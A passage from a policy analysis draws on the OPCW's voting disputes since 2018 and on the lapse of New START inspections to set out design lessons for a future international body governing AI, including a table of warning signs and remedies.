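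The dispute soon spread to the budget, which usually passed by consensus. In October 2018, a budget that included money for the new work won 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the 28 required, with five against and eight abstentions. In November, the full membership rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a Chinese-Russian proposal for a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision. It then passed the budget by 99 to 27. The Moscow Times' *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails* described the proposal as an attempt to undercut the new powers.

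The OPCW used those powers against Syria. In April 2020 its investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the village of Ltamenah three years earlier. Only Russia, China and Iran voted against the council's response that July, the news site Rappler reported. In a second report, the investigators blamed a Syrian helicopter for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in 2018. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. China and Russia voted against the suspension too.

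The findings made official denials harder to believe and left a record that courts might use, but the Security Council, where Russia kept its veto, imposed no punishment. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues considered the Syrian case largely unresolved. Among the drawbacks, OPCW members no longer routinely agreed on budgets, and their disputes became much more public. But relations were already very bad before the June vote, as the Netherlands had expelled Russian intelligence officers in April 2018 for preparing to hack the organisation's network.

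Russia lost its seat on the council five years later, in November 2023, when it came last of four candidates for three Eastern European seats, behind Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania. It was the first time Russia had been off the council, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). The invasion of Ukraine is a more likely cause than the 2018 vote, since Russia kept its seat until 2023.

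Russia has not won back its seat on the OPCW Executive Council. *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, from Germany's mission to the organisation, explains that the region could not agree on a list of candidates in 2025, so the full membership had to choose. Russia received 51 votes, less than half as many as either Slovakia or Slovenia, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. On 24 November 2026 it got 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, its fourth defeat in a row, the Ukrainian agency UNN reported.

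After the vote, Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained at the OPCW's annual conference that countries with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the council, the state broadcaster Vesti reported. That is enough to block a decision. His complaint is self-serving, but an organisation that inspects everybody becomes less credible to the losing side when one alliance can stop its council from acting.

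Even so, Russia has not left. Tarabrin said in November that he hoped OPCW experts would visit Russia in 2027 to examine its claims that Ukraine has used toxic chemicals, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). Russia has sent the OPCW about 40 notes about these claims in three years. It apparently still finds the organisation useful for making accusations, even though the United States accuses Russia of using chemical weapons in the same war.

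China's record at the OPCW is mildly encouraging for the founders of an AI body. China was on the losing side of votes in 2018, 2020 and 2021, as it had been in 2002 over José Bustani, the organisation's director, and each time it remained an active member. But the later votes concerned Syria, and none of the four accused China of anything. Beijing might react quite differently to a vote on whether a Chinese laboratory had broken the rules.

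### How New START ended

Either the United States or Russia could stop New START from working, though neither could outvote the other. In early 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension its terms allowed. Both sides had already halted inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the nonprofit NTI.

The New START inspections proved hard to restart. On 9 August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, saying that the United States was obstructing Russian inspections there, according to SpaceWar. The joint commission, which might have settled the complaint, had not met since October 2021. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia suspended its participation the next month, though the treaty had rules only for withdrawal. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June.

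Both governments still promised to respect the numerical limits, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a later assessment by American officials that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads for parts of 2024. An inspection might have shown whether it did.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. His government apparently never replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit on either country's strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). That day Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and asked for a new, modernised treaty. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026) reported that the White House press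 secretary did not know of any temporary arrangement.

No agreement replaced the treaty, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments would work on one. The United States wanted China in the talks too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) notes that China again refused. The United States had therefore set a condition that Russia could not meet by itself, much as Russia had made inspections depend on the war in Ukraine.

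The 2020 pause in inspections may be the most useful part of this history for an AI agreement. Both sides had a good reason to pause, but they set no end date, and by the time the pandemic eased there was a war. An AI body could lose its inspections in the same way if it paused them after a cyberattack or a dispute over visas.

### Warning signs and remedies

| Warning sign | Example | Possible remedy | Record |
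|---|---|---|---|
| Members insist on solving everything at once | Space weapons since 2008 | A narrow mandate | Good, in the Outer Space Treaty and the early IAEA |
| One subject has to wait for another | Conference on Disarmament | A separate agreement and vote for each subject | Little, as a formal rule against linkage |
| Votes turn to questions of guilt | OPCW since 2018 | Voting only on technical matters | Some, for lists of chemicals |
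| A major power loses its place on the board | Russia at the OPCW | Seats reserved by capability | Good, at the IAEA |
| A member breaks the rules | Syria | Suspension of its rights | Used against a weak state only |
| Inspections pause with no date for resuming | New START | Automatic restart, and long notice before withdrawal | Untested for the restart, thin for the notice |

Narrow mandates have the best record, but they have worked mainly where the great powers gave up things they did not badly want. That would be true of reporting standards for AI incidents but not of a limit on AI training, however narrowly the founders wrote it.

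Russia kept its designated seat on the IAEA's board after invading Ukraine, but the other members could still criticise it. In March 2022 the board condemned Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites by 26 votes to 2, with Russia and China against.

Limiting linkage is mostly a matter of drafting. The founders could put standards, incident reports and limits on development in separate agreements, so that a state could reject one and stay in the others. They could also let a working group continue until members voted to close it, instead of requiring consensus each year to renew it. Either rule would have made obstruction harder at the Conference on Disarmament. Neither could stop a government from inventing a technical objection to hide a complaint about Taiwan or tariffs. The Soviet Union gave up its own link in 1963 because its interests had changed, not because a rule required it.

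Some evidence supports keeping technical decisions apart from political ones. In late 2018, while OPCW members were fighting over the budget, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, to the most restricted list of chemicals. Russia, which Britain blamed for that attack, made five proposals of its own, McLeish reports. In November 2019 members adopted additions from both sides by consensus, the first time they had changed the lists.

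Deciding what counts as technical is difficult. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a scientific question, but the answer could keep a Chinese company's product off the market. The 2018 dispute began over whether members could assign blame without amending the treaty, so an AI body's founding text should list the matters open to a vote and specify who settles disagreements about the list.

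Suspension has worked as a formal penalty against Syria, which could do little damage in return, but nobody has tried it on a state whose cooperation the organisation needed. A rule listing the duties that continue during a quarrel might be more useful for China or the United States. A side that stopped attending meetings, for instance, would still have to report incidents and admit inspectors.

The notice required for withdrawal varies. New START required three months, the 2014 space draft six months and the Outer Space Treaty a year. No state has left the Outer Space Treaty, so its notice period has never been tested. Three months would be short for an AI agreement, because a government could prepare a large training run in secret, give notice and start the run almost as soon as it was free to leave. A year would give the other side time to respond, but only if inspectors kept their access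 until the last day. Russia's conduct in 2022 gives little reason to expect a power that has decided to leave to allow that.
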